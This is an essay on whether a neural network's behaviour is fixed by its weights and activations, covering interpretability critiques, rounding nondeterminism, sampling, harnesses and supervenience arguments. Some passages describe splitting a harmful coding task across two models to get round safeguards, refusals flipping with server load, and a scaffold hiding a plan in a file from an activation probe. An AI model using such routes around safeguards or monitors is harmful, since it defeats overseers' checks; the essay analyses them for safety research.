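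The details Rabiza has in mind are physical. A description of a network as a series of matrix operations leaves out the hardware that performs them. This omission is harmless here because the network's output is the same on any hardware that computes it correctly.

Other omissions matter more, such as the components left out of a circuit. The error terms in an attribution graph are placeholders, so by the standard that Rabiza attributes to Craver, the graph is still a sketch even when its numbers match the model exactly on one prompt. Anyone who prefers a readable sketch to the full trace has to show on which inputs the missing parts don't matter.

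Rabiza concedes that mechanistic accounts typically miss the effects of unexpected kinds of input. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has a more basic objection. She doubts that a map of a program's parts is enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza answers that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits and features. The map then has fewer parts, but researchers also have to justify their choice of units.

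### Studying behaviour at its own level

Other critics think that researchers are studying neural networks at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. They think AI researchers should look for regularities at a higher level, as meteorologists and psychologists do. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and most psychologists explain decisions without adding up the contributions of neurons.

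People who hold this view also point to the size of models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, something far smaller might be able to replace the model. This is a good argument against expecting one short description of everything a model does. It is a weaker argument against explaining a single behaviour, or against writing a long description that people can consult part by part, as engineers do with large programs that none of them could memorise.

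The argument about edge cases is a more serious problem for claims about all inputs. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation is likely to leave these cases out, although they are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in interpretability research. A 2020 paper found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used another dataset. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to produce a partial account of one task. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave lower priority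 to sparse autoencoders after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

These are real disappointments, but each concerns a particular method. The essay's verdict that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was also disputed at the time. Three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast. The decomposition of a small language model's weights described in the previous section also came after the essay.

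As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to control a model. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the components matters more than any component alone. But a pattern that makes a model more honest on tested prompts has the same limits as any other intervention, and higher-level rules can also miss edge cases.

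### Facts that only a simulation reveals

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a philosophical account of how a higher level could depend completely on a lower one and still need its own methods. Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulating the system.

Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some starting patterns are easy to predict. A square of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours. But a pattern of five cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever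 except to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

On Bedau's definition, even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate a weakly emergent state, so the limitation is not due to human intelligence. He also cites a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually stabilise. That proof does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes in a fixed number of steps.

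Whether a network's behaviour is weakly emergent depends on the network and the behaviour. The peak in the two-unit network's output is not weakly emergent, since anyone can find it from the weights without trying any inputs. The question is open for large networks. Bedau had no proof of weak emergence even for the R pentomino and defended his claim on empirical grounds. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the limited upside of interpretability*, suggests that the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI agent will do in an environment will generally be to run it there. If so, knowing all the weights would give researchers little advantage over testing.

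Researchers could still look for laws at the higher level. In the Game of Life, a glider is a group of five living cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Bedau explains that we can run many random starting patterns to learn that most of them soon produce a glider, and to measure how often this happens. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that large-scale states must be compressible, as well as impossible to derive without simulation, to count as weakly emergent. This helps explain why the higher level is worth studying, since a compressible pattern can be described without recording every detail. But we can't tell from a law about most starting patterns what a particular one will do. A researcher who knows only laws of this kind about a network can't make claims about every input.

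### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists had a version of this debate before it became prominent in AI. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested whether complete data would lead to understanding. They chose a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers, and simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor and remove any of them, and they applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip.

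When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, because they carried out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game happened to need. It would be wrong to call these *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors. Recording activity was also misleading. Five transistors that they displayed responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it.

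Other methods did better. A statistical analysis of which regions influenced others correctly showed that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed some influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and revealed the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real structure without explaining how the processor handles information.

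The study shows that complete access to a deterministic system is not enough to explain it, at least with these methods and so little variety in behaviour. Jonas and Kording note that they observed only the start of each game and that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can design inputs that make a network repeat a single operation.

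The processor is also evidence against the idea that complex systems resist mechanistic explanation, since students learn a good explanation of how it works. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends data to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. But people designed the processor this way, whereas training produces a network without such a plan, so we can't assume that a similar explanation exists for a network.

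### Partial accounts and several levels

An incomplete sketch can still be useful. Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced how earlier layers build up to these neurons, from simple edge filters to lines and then to curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their account, and showed it and InceptionV1 the same artificial images. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

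This is a demanding test because a verbal description like "something that detects curves" can't serve as a weight, so Cammarata and colleagues had to turn each part of their explanation into numbers. The test covered only part of the network and a limited set of images, so it supports their account of curve detection but doesn't show how InceptionV1 will classify every picture.

Researchers can study higher levels and still give mechanistic explanations. Rabiza points out that mechanisms are nested, so a part in one explanation can be a whole mechanism in another, and that researchers choose how far down to go based on what they need to know. A pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, like those Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying, could be a part in a mechanistic explanation if researchers can establish what produces it and what it affects.

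The glider shows how this can work. Anyone can apply the rules of the Game of Life to its five cells and confirm that after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. So the glider will keep moving this way forever on an otherwise empty grid, and nobody needs to simulate the rest. Gliders can also serve as signals in logic gates, and we can explain how those gates work without mentioning individual cells. But the law that a glider keeps moving this way holds only while nothing comes close enough to disturb it. A similar law about part of a neural network would have to specify what the rest of the network must be doing for it to hold.

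## The view that weights and activations leave something out

On a third view, a neural network's behaviour is determined partly by things outside the network, which a record of only its weights and activations leaves out. Similarly, a glider in the Game of Life keeps moving only while nothing outside it interferes. The things outside a whole network include the chip that does its arithmetic, the software that supplies its input and picks words from its output, and the world those words are about. The view counts some of these among the things that determine behaviour.

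We can assess this view by asking, for each possible omission, whether the network's behaviour could differ while its weights and input stayed the same. If it could, we can then ask whether the behaviour could still differ if every activation stayed the same too.

### The order of addition

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they often must round after an addition. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

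Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a computer working at its usual precision calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In another demonstration, adding eight numbers that should sum to zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer, and the order of addition can change from one request to the next. Companies process many people's requests together in batches, and the programs that do the sums on a graphics chip (GPU), called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, a kernel may split one sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial results.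 The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service.

Given exactly the same set of requests, the server as a whole is deterministic, but it looks random to an individual user, who can't see the other requests. Many engineers had attributed this randomness to parallel cores, which finish in an unpredictable order and have their results added as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models because the operations in a model's normal forward pass don't add results in order of arrival, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

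The company measured the effect by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. There were 80 different answers, and the most common occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, although it comes from a single prompt. In a test on a smaller model, the switch increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

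Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also varied the hardware. They ran four language models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and again always picked the most probable token. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With it, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. With the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero.

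This was the most extreme result. With only 30 problems, a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems and a set of easy programming tasks, the standard deviations for the four models in BF16 were between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

Rounding errors can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another set-up, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. The different word becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the answer can change too. On the larger set of mathematics problems, over 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

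So on real machines, the output can differ even when the architecture, weights and prompt stay the same. The claim that behaviour supervenes on these three is true of the mathematical function, which involves no rounding, but not exactly true of the computers that approximate it. As noted earlier, supervenience implies nothing about cases that almost match. In these experiments, the arithmetic in two runs almost matches, but the texts can be quite different.

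However, the activations also differ between these runs. The probabilities of "know" and "have" changed because the sums that produced them changed. If we count those sums among the activations, rounding is not an example of two runs with the same weights and activations but different outputs. It shows only that the weights, architecture and input don't determine the output.

The missing facts are fairly easy to add to the base here, because they concern how a computer carries out a known list of operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building batch-invariant kernels into another widely used system for running models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that such kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU, and presents a method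 meant to make the results match to the last bit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that driver versions and library updates can also alter the arithmetic.

Rounding also has little effect on most explanations. The weights explain why "Queens" and "New York" were nearly tied at the 103rd token, which is most of what anyone would want to know about that choice, but not why a particular user got the rarer answer. This matters more when a model is nearly tied between refusing and helping. It might refuse a request on a quiet server and comply on a busy one, and a researcher who tested it on a quiet server would have no reason to expect the difference.

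### The random draw

Most chatbots run at a temperature above zero, so their software draws each token at random, using probabilities computed from the network's raw scores. The software divides these scores by the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and no other token is in contention, the first has a probability of e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T)). Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises this probability from 73 to 88 per cent without changing the network's scores.

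Because each token is drawn at random from the probabilities the model computes, two people can get different texts from the same prompt even when the weights and every activation are the same. The weights and activations together therefore don't determine the text.

We defined behaviour as the network's own output, so this is not a counterexample to the supervenience of behaviour. If we add the sampling rule to the base, the probability of any whole text is fixed too. This partly answers the objection that our claim is true only by definition and that people read texts, not probabilities. For a text of three tokens, the probability is p(t₁ | prompt) · p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂), and each factor is calculated from the network's scores. The base still doesn't determine which text will be drawn. In practice, a computer makes the draw with a pseudo-random generator, which starts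 from a number called a seed, so adding the seed and the state of the generator to the base would determine the text as well.

Knowing the probabilities can be more useful than seeing the texts. Suppose a network gives a one in a thousand chance to a token that begins a dangerous answer. Someone who draws 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the dangerous one, but a million users would see it about a thousand times. A researcher who reads the probabilities for that prompt finds the token on the first run.

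The sampling rule can also remove such an answer altogether. In their tests with random draws, Yuan and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, with a value of 0.95. The software then picks only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the total probability. This might exclude the dangerous token, even though the same network would sometimes produce it without the setting. So a claim that a chatbot never gives a certain answer is partly a claim about the sampling rule.

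The random draw and the rounding are easy to confuse because both make texts differ. Yuan and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's competition score still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups in BF16 after averaging over 16 random runs per problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) avoids this confusion by comparing token probabilities instead of texts, which can reveal changes in the arithmetic even when the text is the same.

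### The software around the network

A language model that does more than answer single questions usually runs inside a larger program called a harness or scaffold. The harness assembles the text the network receives at each step, stores notes between steps, and runs any tools the network's output calls for. The same model can produce very different results in different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form ARC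 Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The best scores were 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

Those two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
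|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at the maximum effort setting and 80 at the low one. Effort greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but hardly changes it in the other, so someone who tested the model in only one harness would reach the wrong conclusion about how much its performance depends on reasoning effort.

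People often credit such a score to the model alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 99.9 per cent figure was widely compared with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harnesses. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

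The two harnesses send the network different inputs, so its outputs can differ even though its weights are the same. They therefore don't show that the output can change while both the weights and the input stay the same. The whole system's success over a long game differs between the harnesses because it depends on what each step passes to the next.

A harness that leaves the weights and the computation unchanged can affect the network only through its input. A claim that covered every input would therefore hold in every such harness, including those that nobody has built yet. A claim based on a set of tested inputs might not hold in a new harness, which may produce texts unlike any in the test set, such as a long record of earlier moves in a notation that the model made up.

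GPT-6 Astra did make up such a notation. ARC Prize found notes on the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans, written in a shorthand resembling computer code. In a third harness, which let it run programs, the model wrote software for each game. For one game with a maze and moving guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Those files contain part of the explanation for a late move in that game. The network's activations at that step would show it responding to the files' contents or results, but not how an earlier step had produced them.

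Even a claim about every input to a network may not cover what a larger system does with the network's outputs. In 2024 Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker can split a harmful programming task between two models. A strong model with good safeguards solves the difficult parts, each of which looks innocent, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the simple but malicious parts. Even if the strong model never wrote malicious code on any input, the system would still produce it.

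### What a network's states are about

People say that AI models "believe", "want" and "deceive", and much of the interest in looking inside networks comes from wanting to check such descriptions. Many philosophers think that what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the believer. If they are right, two networks with the same weights and activations could have different beliefs.

This view is called externalism, and the best-known argument for it is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. Each of us has a twin there who is the same on the inside, apart from having XYZ where we have water, which doesn't affect the argument. When we say "water", we refer to H₂O, and when our twins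 say it, they refer to XYZ. So what is in a speaker's head does not settle what a word means. Philosophers extended the conclusion to beliefs, arguing that when a person on Earth believes there is water in the ocean, the twin believes something else.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it registers one temperature and aims at another. If externalism is correct, he says, an AI system's attitudes probably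 depend on its environment as well as on its internal computation.

Suppose that someone on Earth and someone on Twin Earth each train a network on stories and weather reports that never mention chemistry, and that the two collections match letter for letter. With the same starting weights and training procedure, the networks end up with the same weights, and the same prompt produces the same activations in both. But one has learned from texts about H₂O and the other from texts about XYZ, so on an externalist theory, any beliefs they have about "water" are different beliefs.

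Training history can matter in the same way. Chalmers describes theories on which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. In some versions, what it represents depends on the conditions in which the system evolved or learned. For example, a unit in an image classifier might respond equally to wolves and huskies. If the training photographs included wolves but no huskies, the unit represents wolves on such a theory and makes a mistake whenever it responds to a husky. If they included huskies but no wolves, it represents huskies, and responding to a wolf is the mistake. Two networks with these histories could have exactly the same weights, though this would be an unlikely coincidence.

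The twin networks return the same probabilities for every text, and the two classifiers return the same numbers for every photograph. Only the correct description of what they are doing differs. Externalism therefore doesn't challenge the view that a network's outputs supervene on its weights and activations, but it does challenge anyone who wants to infer what a network believes from its weights and activations.

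Whether it also affects claims about deception depends on the case. Suppose that both twin networks represent that there is "water" in a well, and both tell a thirsty traveller that there is none, in order to keep the traveller away. One is lying about H₂O and the other about XYZ, but both are lying, so a researcher who wanted to detect lies could ignore the difference. A more troublesome case is a network with no training history, whose weights somebody set by tossing coins, and which by luck returns exactly the same outputs as a network that lies. On a theory that gets all content from learning or evolution, the untrained network's states represent nothing, so it can't lie. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory, at least when deciding which systems are dangerous.

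Chalmers suggests several ways for interpretability to accommodate externalism. Researchers could interpret facts about the environment too, though it isn't obvious in advance which to include, and some may be unknown. Or they could limit themselves to "narrow content", which depends only on a system's internal states. He thinks all mental states have narrow content alongside their wider content. Researchers could also use environmental facts where these are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. He thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. This seems right for the traveller at the well, since "the clear liquid around here" describes what both networks are hiding.

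Others have given the environment a larger role. The book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses externalist theories of meaning to build models for interpreting AI. It also considers what follows from combining these theories with Andy Clark and Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis, according to which something outside the body, such as a notebook a person relies on, can be part of that person's mind. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's notes and programs might count as part of the system that was playing the games. If so, the network's weights and activations would not include all of the system's internal states, let alone its surroundings.

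A sceptic could reply that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a network, because its weights and input already predict every output. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better, but he defends propositional attitudes on the grounds that they give reasons for actions, capture generalisations that a calculation misses, and are easier for people to understand. So a dispute over which planet's liquid a network has beliefs about may matter for explaining its outputs, but it doesn't affect the outputs themselves.

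### Explanations that depend on the substrate

Some AI safety researchers criticise mechanistic interpretability more broadly, as part of a "causal–mechanistic paradigm" based on the assumption that we can explain precisely what an AI system does by breaking it into smaller causal parts. In their view, this approach also depends on the assumptions that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's methods to keep working, and that facts about this structure will remain a reliable guide to behaviour.

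The critics' central term is "substrate", which roughly means the environment a system runs in, which people usually take for granted. The weights are only numbers and do nothing until an architecture specifies how to combine them. The architecture in turn needs software and a chip. Each layer is a substrate for the one above it, and an explanation at one layer assumes that the layers below stay the same. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist David Marr. A cash register adds numbers using a particular base-ten method, which its gears carry out. Knowing all about the gears would be little help in repairing an electronic till, although both machines add.

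They cite a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two audio tones apart. The resulting circuit depended on some parts that had no connection to the path from input to output. These parts affected their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling, which a digital design is supposed to make irrelevant. A complete diagram of the logic would therefore have left out part of what made the circuit work.

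Thompson's circuit is a real example of a base that is too narrow, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. His algorithm selected circuits by how they performed on a physical chip, so the circuits could depend on that chip's peculiarities. Training an ordinary network adjusts numbers that other machines can then use, and engineers design those machines to do the same arithmetic, though rounding errors show that they don't fully succeed. But batch-invariant kernels removed the variation in the Feynman answers, whereas no change to the logic diagram would have explained how Thompson's circuit behaved.

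Other examples concern whether methods for interpreting one kind of system work on another. Mamba is a type of language model that processes text by repeatedly updating an internal state instead of using a transformer's attention. In 2024 Ali and colleagues showed that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter the tools for interpreting transformers to use them on Mamba. Larger changes in architecture might require entirely new tools, and the critics worry especially about AI systems that design new architectures or modify themselves.

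That is a serious practical concern, but it doesn't show that an explanation of a present network is incomplete. The existence of electric cars doesn't make a mechanic's explanation of a petrol engine incomplete. Weights also don't determine behaviour by themselves, because the same numbers define different functions in different architectures. Anyone who includes the architecture in the base already accepts this part of the critics' argument.

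Their argument about scaffolds is harder to answer. Suppose researchers develop a probe that detects planning in a model's activations. Engineers then put the model in a harness where it writes its plans to a file, a few lines at a time, and reads them back when it needs them. At any step, the activations may contain only a fragment of the plan, too little for the probe to detect. The weights haven't changed, and the probe may still be accurate on the inputs its developers tested. But the plan is now spread across the model and the file, and the probe measures only the model's activations.

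### What it costs to widen the base

A defender of supervenience can respond to all of these cases by expanding the base to include whatever was missing. Texts supervene on the weights, architecture, input, order of operations, sampling rule and seed. The outcome of a game supervenes on these plus the harness and the game itself. If externalism is right, beliefs supervene on a base that also includes the environment and the training history. Chalmers lists a system's history and the relevant environmental facts among the things an interpreter may need. The defender can keep adding whatever still seems to be missing until the base is the entire world.

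Each addition makes supervenience easier to defend but less useful. The optimistic view described earlier was attractive because researchers can inspect every weight and activation. They can't inspect everything in the wider base in the same way. The order of operations and the seed are easy to record or hold fixed. A harness is an ordinary program that someone can read, but its effects depend on what it brings in from websites, users and other models, and nobody can list all of that in advance. Training history is even harder to inspect, because the companies behind many commercial models don't publish their training data, and even a complete archive would be too large for anyone to read.

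Interpretability methods don't inspect these additions. A probe reads activations, and parameter decomposition divides up weights. A researcher who uses these methods to claim that a deployed assistant will not deceive its users also needs other evidence about the sampling rule, the harness and what the assistant's internal states represent.

The alternative is to keep the narrow base and claim less. For example, the weights, architecture and input do determine the probabilities that a network assigns to the next token under exact arithmetic.

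## From the whole network to its parts: the recombination argument

A network's weights, architecture and input determine what the whole network computes. In the terms defined earlier, this is global supervenience. But researchers usually want to make claims about a part of the network, such as that a certain attention head copies names, and they want those claims to hold on new inputs and preferably in other networks too. Such claims need strong individual supervenience, under which any two components with the same intrinsic properties do the same thing, wherever they are.

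The unit h2 in the small network has already failed this requirement, because its effect on the output depends on c, a weight outside it. But we can't tell from one failure when the inference from whole to parts is safe. Philosophers have debated that inference since the 1980s, mostly using minds and brains as examples. The application to neural networks below is our own.

### Petrie's two worlds

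Strong individual supervenience implies global supervenience. If each individual's B-properties fix its A-properties, two worlds that match in B, individual by individual, must also match in A. Philosophers dispute whether global supervenience implies strong individual supervenience. In 1984 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim published what he took to be a proof that the two were equivalent.

Many philosophers of mind wanted to say that the mental depends on the physical without being reducible to it. As Paull and Sider (1992) explain in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, global supervenience seemed to allow this because it makes no claim about particular individuals. It apparently allows some physically identical things to differ mentally.

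Bradford Petrie replied to Kim in 1987 with two worlds, one base property P and one supervening property S.

| | World 1: x | World 1: y | World 2: x* | World 2: y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has P | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Has S | yes | no | no | no |

Both x and x* have P, but only x has S, so S does not strongly supervene on P. Global supervenience only restricts worlds that have the same pattern of P, and these two worlds have different patterns, with two things having P in World 1 and one in World 2. Petrie concluded that global supervenience could hold where strong supervenience failed. Kim accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also claimed that the example shows global supervenience can hold where weak individual supervenience fails, since x and y are in the same world and both have P, but only one has S.

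### Isolated duplicates

Paull and Sider pointed out that Petrie's argument examined only two possible worlds, while global supervenience is a claim about all of them. One pair of worlds can refute such a claim but can't establish it. (Similarly, a circuit that matches a network on every tested input may still differ from it on others.) Petrie could not reply by asking us to suppose that only two worlds are possible. We can suppose that there are only two people, because there might have been only two, but which worlds are possible could not have been different.

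Paull and Sider also had a reason to expect trouble in the worlds that Petrie left out. It seems that a person walking down a street opposite a building could have been walking there even if nobody had put up the building. They generalise this into a principle of isolation: for any object in any world, some world contains only a duplicate of that object, its parts, and whatever must exist if they do. Suppose that P and S are intrinsic properties and that x and x* have no parts. Isolating x and isolating x* produces two more worlds.

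| | World 3: duplicate of x | World 4: duplicate of x* |
|---|---|---|
| Has P | yes | yes |
| Has S | yes | no |

These worlds have the same pattern of P but different patterns of S, so S does not globally supervene on P. On this reading, both kinds of supervenience fail in Petrie's example, so it can't show that one can hold without the other.

Paull and Sider nevertheless agreed with Petrie's conclusion and found a better argument for it. They defined a property M, which a thing has if it has P and something in its world has Q.

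| | World 5: a | World 5: b | World 6: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has P | yes | no | yes |
| Has Q | no | yes | no |
| Has M | yes | no | no |

In every world, the definition determines which things have M once we know which have P and which have Q, so M globally supervenes on P and Q. But a and c are alike in P and Q, and only a has M, so strong supervenience fails. Isolating a does not change this result. A duplicate of a alone in a world would not have M, because nothing there would have Q.

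Paull and Sider stipulated that the base contains only P and Q, so a and c match in every base property. This answers Klagge's 1995 objection that if we allow a property like M, we should also allow properties such as "has P and is not alone", which a has and c lacks. Klagge's objection does show that the example works because M is relational and the base properties are not. Kim had already suggested, in a 1993 response to Paull and Sider, that one kind of supervenience can hold without the other only in such cases.

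### A wayward atom and a wayward weight

Kim had also drawn a larger lesson from Petrie, that global supervenience is too weak to count as dependence. In 1989 he imagined a world just like ours except that one hydrogen atom in deep space is slightly out of place and nobody has a mind. Global supervenience alone doesn't exclude this, because that world differs physically from ours.

Paull and Sider answer that the same complaint would apply to strong supervenience, which does not exclude a mindless near-duplicate of George Bush with one atom of his brain displaced, because the two men are not exactly alike. They then argue against Kim that the world with the wayward atom is no threat if it is impossible. If it is possible, the mental depends on the physical in a very odd way, since minds depend on where that atom is. To show that a dependence can be this odd, they define a "schmind", which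 something has if it is bipedal and the universe contains no more than a zillion atoms. One atom over that limit, anywhere in the universe, would leave everyone without a schmind, yet whether something has one is a wholly physical matter.

The odd kind of dependence is hard to believe in for minds but common in networks. Flipping one of the bits that store a small weight can multiply the weight by an enormous factor, which may ruin the output on almost every input. But changing c in the small network has no effect on the output for any input from 0 to 10. Supervenience is consistent with both cases, so a researcher has to study the network itself to find out which weights matter and for which inputs.

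### Two duplicates in one world

*Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* (Moyer 2008) works out exactly when the different kinds of supervenience coincide. Its main tool is a recombination principle: for any individual in one world and any individual in another, there is a third world that contains a duplicate of each. Like the principle of isolation, recombination takes a thing out of its surroundings, but it also puts it together with another thing.

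Moyer first applies the principle to weak individual supervenience, which compares individuals only within a world. Suppose b has F and G in one world, c has F but not G in another, and neither world contains two things that share F but differ in G. If F and G are intrinsic, the principle implies that there is also a world containing both a thing with F and G and a thing with F but not G. Weak supervenience therefore fails too.

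The argument about global supervenience uses a more exact definition than the one about "overall patterns". We pair off the individuals in one world with those in another, one to one. The pairing preserves B if each individual has the same B-properties as its partner. A globally supervenes on B if every pairing that preserves B also preserves A. We can also pair a world with itself, and when we do, nothing has to be its own partner. Moyer's proof then goes as follows, for intrinsic properties:

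1. Suppose that strong supervenience fails. Then there are individuals b and c, possibly in different worlds, that are alike in B and different in A.
2. By the recombination principle, some world contains a duplicate of each, b′ and c′. Duplicates share their intrinsic properties, so b′ and c′ are also alike in B and different in A.
3. Pair this world with itself by making b′ and c′ each other's partners and everything else its own partner.
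4. This pairing preserves B, because b′ and c′ are alike in B. It does not preserve A, because they differ in A.
5. So A does not globally supervene on B.

So whenever strong supervenience fails for intrinsic properties, global supervenience fails too. Since strong supervenience implies global supervenience, the two are equivalent for such properties. The swap also answers Petrie's example without relying on isolation. Exchanging x and y in World 1 preserves P, because both have it, but doesn't preserve S.

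Swapping things within one world is open to the objection that a world can't differ from itself, and Moyer acknowledges in a note that the older, looser definition would not support this step. But Karen Bennett had reached a similar result in 2004 using isolated duplicates, which let her compare different worlds. She argued that for intrinsic properties, even a much weaker kind of global supervenience implies the strong individual kind. This weaker kind requires only that if some pairing preserves B, then some pairing, possibly a different one, preserves A.

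That requirement is generally very loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an invented property, being "griffic". If only the Eiffel Tower and the Queen Mother were griffic, a physically identical world would also have to contain exactly two griffic things, but they could be a tea towel and the Grand Canyon.

The recombination principle can be challenged. A particle might be unable to have a charge without an electric field around it, in which case an intrinsic property of one thing restricts what else can exist. Moyer responds by defining "intrinsic" so that no intrinsic property can do this. He admits that this only changes the question to whether the properties we care about are intrinsic in this demanding sense.

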